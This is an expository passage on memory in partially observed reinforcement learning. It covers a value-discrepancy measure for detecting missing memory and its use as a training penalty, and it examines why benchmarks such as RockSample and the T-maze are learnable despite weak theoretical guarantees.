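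If the agent turned up or down with equal probability, both methods would give 0.5 and the discrepancy would be zero. But Allen and colleagues prove that if at least one memoryless policy has a nonzero discrepancy, then all memoryless policies do, except for a set of measure zero. For a fully observed problem, the discrepancy is always zero.

But a discrepancy of zero doesn't prove that memory is useless. In the Parity Check problem, the agent sees two colours in turn, and the right choice depends on whether they belong to the same family. One colour alone doesn't help predict the reward, so every observation has an average value of 0 under both methods. Giving the agent one random bit of memory breaks the symmetry and almost always produces a discrepancy.

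The measure detects that something is missing, but not whether an agent can learn it. For an agent that sees the step number and acts at random on the lock with 21 steps and two actions, the correct first action has a Monte Carlo value of $2^{-19}$, while the one-step method gives both first actions $2^{-20}$. The discrepancy is nonzero, as the theorem predicts, but it is only about one in a million, and measuring it would take about as many episodes as opening the lock.

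Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy as a training signal. Their recurrent agent learns two value estimates with different $\lambda$ and is penalized for the squared difference between them, which trains its memory to store whatever makes the two agree. They tested it on Battleship, a partially observed version of Pac-Man and two sizes of RockSample, with 30 runs of each method. On all four, the agent learned faster than ordinary recurrent PPO and ended with significantly higher rewards. In the larger RockSample problem, the ordinary agents soon learned to leave the grid for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. On small classic problems the penalty made no difference, since both methods were already almost optimal.

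### What success without a guarantee shows

When a network learns a partially observed task, the task may satisfy a known condition with good constants, or the known conditions may be stronger than learning requires. Benchmarks help show which is true because their simulators contain the full model, so anyone can compute the constants.

In RockSample on an 11-by-11 grid with 11 rocks, each rock is good or bad with equal probability, which gives 2,048 combinations. The sensor tests one rock at a time and is right at least 75% of the time for any rock. To satisfy the multi-step revealing condition, some series of actions must involve all 11 rocks, so the number of steps $m$ is at least 12. With $A = 16$ actions, $A^m$ is at least about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. But the agents in POBAX improved on memoryless ones within 5 million steps.

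The condition is stronger than the task needs. It requires the observations to distinguish every two mixtures of hidden states, including an even number of good rocks from an odd number, though no decision in RockSample depends on that difference. The rover needs to know about the rock in front of it and can learn about the others later. A condition that accounted for which hidden facts matter for which decisions might explain why such tasks are learnable, but the general conditions don't make this distinction.

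The T-maze supports the same conclusion. For a corridor of ten cells and four actions, $A^m$ is about 17 million, while a million steps contain fewer than 100,000 complete walks through the corridor. But even an agent that moves at random reaches the junction often enough to get rewards, which it would not do in a lock of the same length.

Most of the benchmark results also show only an improvement over agents without memory, which is weaker than a guarantee of a policy close to the best one. In Battleship, Tao and colleagues compared the agents with a policy that tracks the probabilities of all ship positions, and the agents did worse. In RockSample, the ordinary recurrent agents learned to leave the grid immediately, and their steady reward alone didn't show that they were missing most of the reward available.

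The tasks are also not a random sample. Tao and colleagues left out a third maze because none of their three methods could cope with its size and rare rewards. They also left out "needle in a haystack" tasks, such as repeating a shuffled deck of 52 cards backwards, because these mainly test the length of an agent's memory. Both decisions make sense for a benchmark meant to show differences between methods, but they remove many of the tasks most like the lock. A high success rate on the remaining tasks therefore can't show that hard cases are rare.

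A more direct test would vary one constant at a time. RockSample allows this because the designer can change the number of rocks and the sensor's accuracy separately. If training time grew about as fast as $A^m$ as rocks were added, the multi-step condition would describe a real obstacle for neural networks. If it grew only in proportion to the number of rocks, the agents would be exploiting structure that the condition does not capture.
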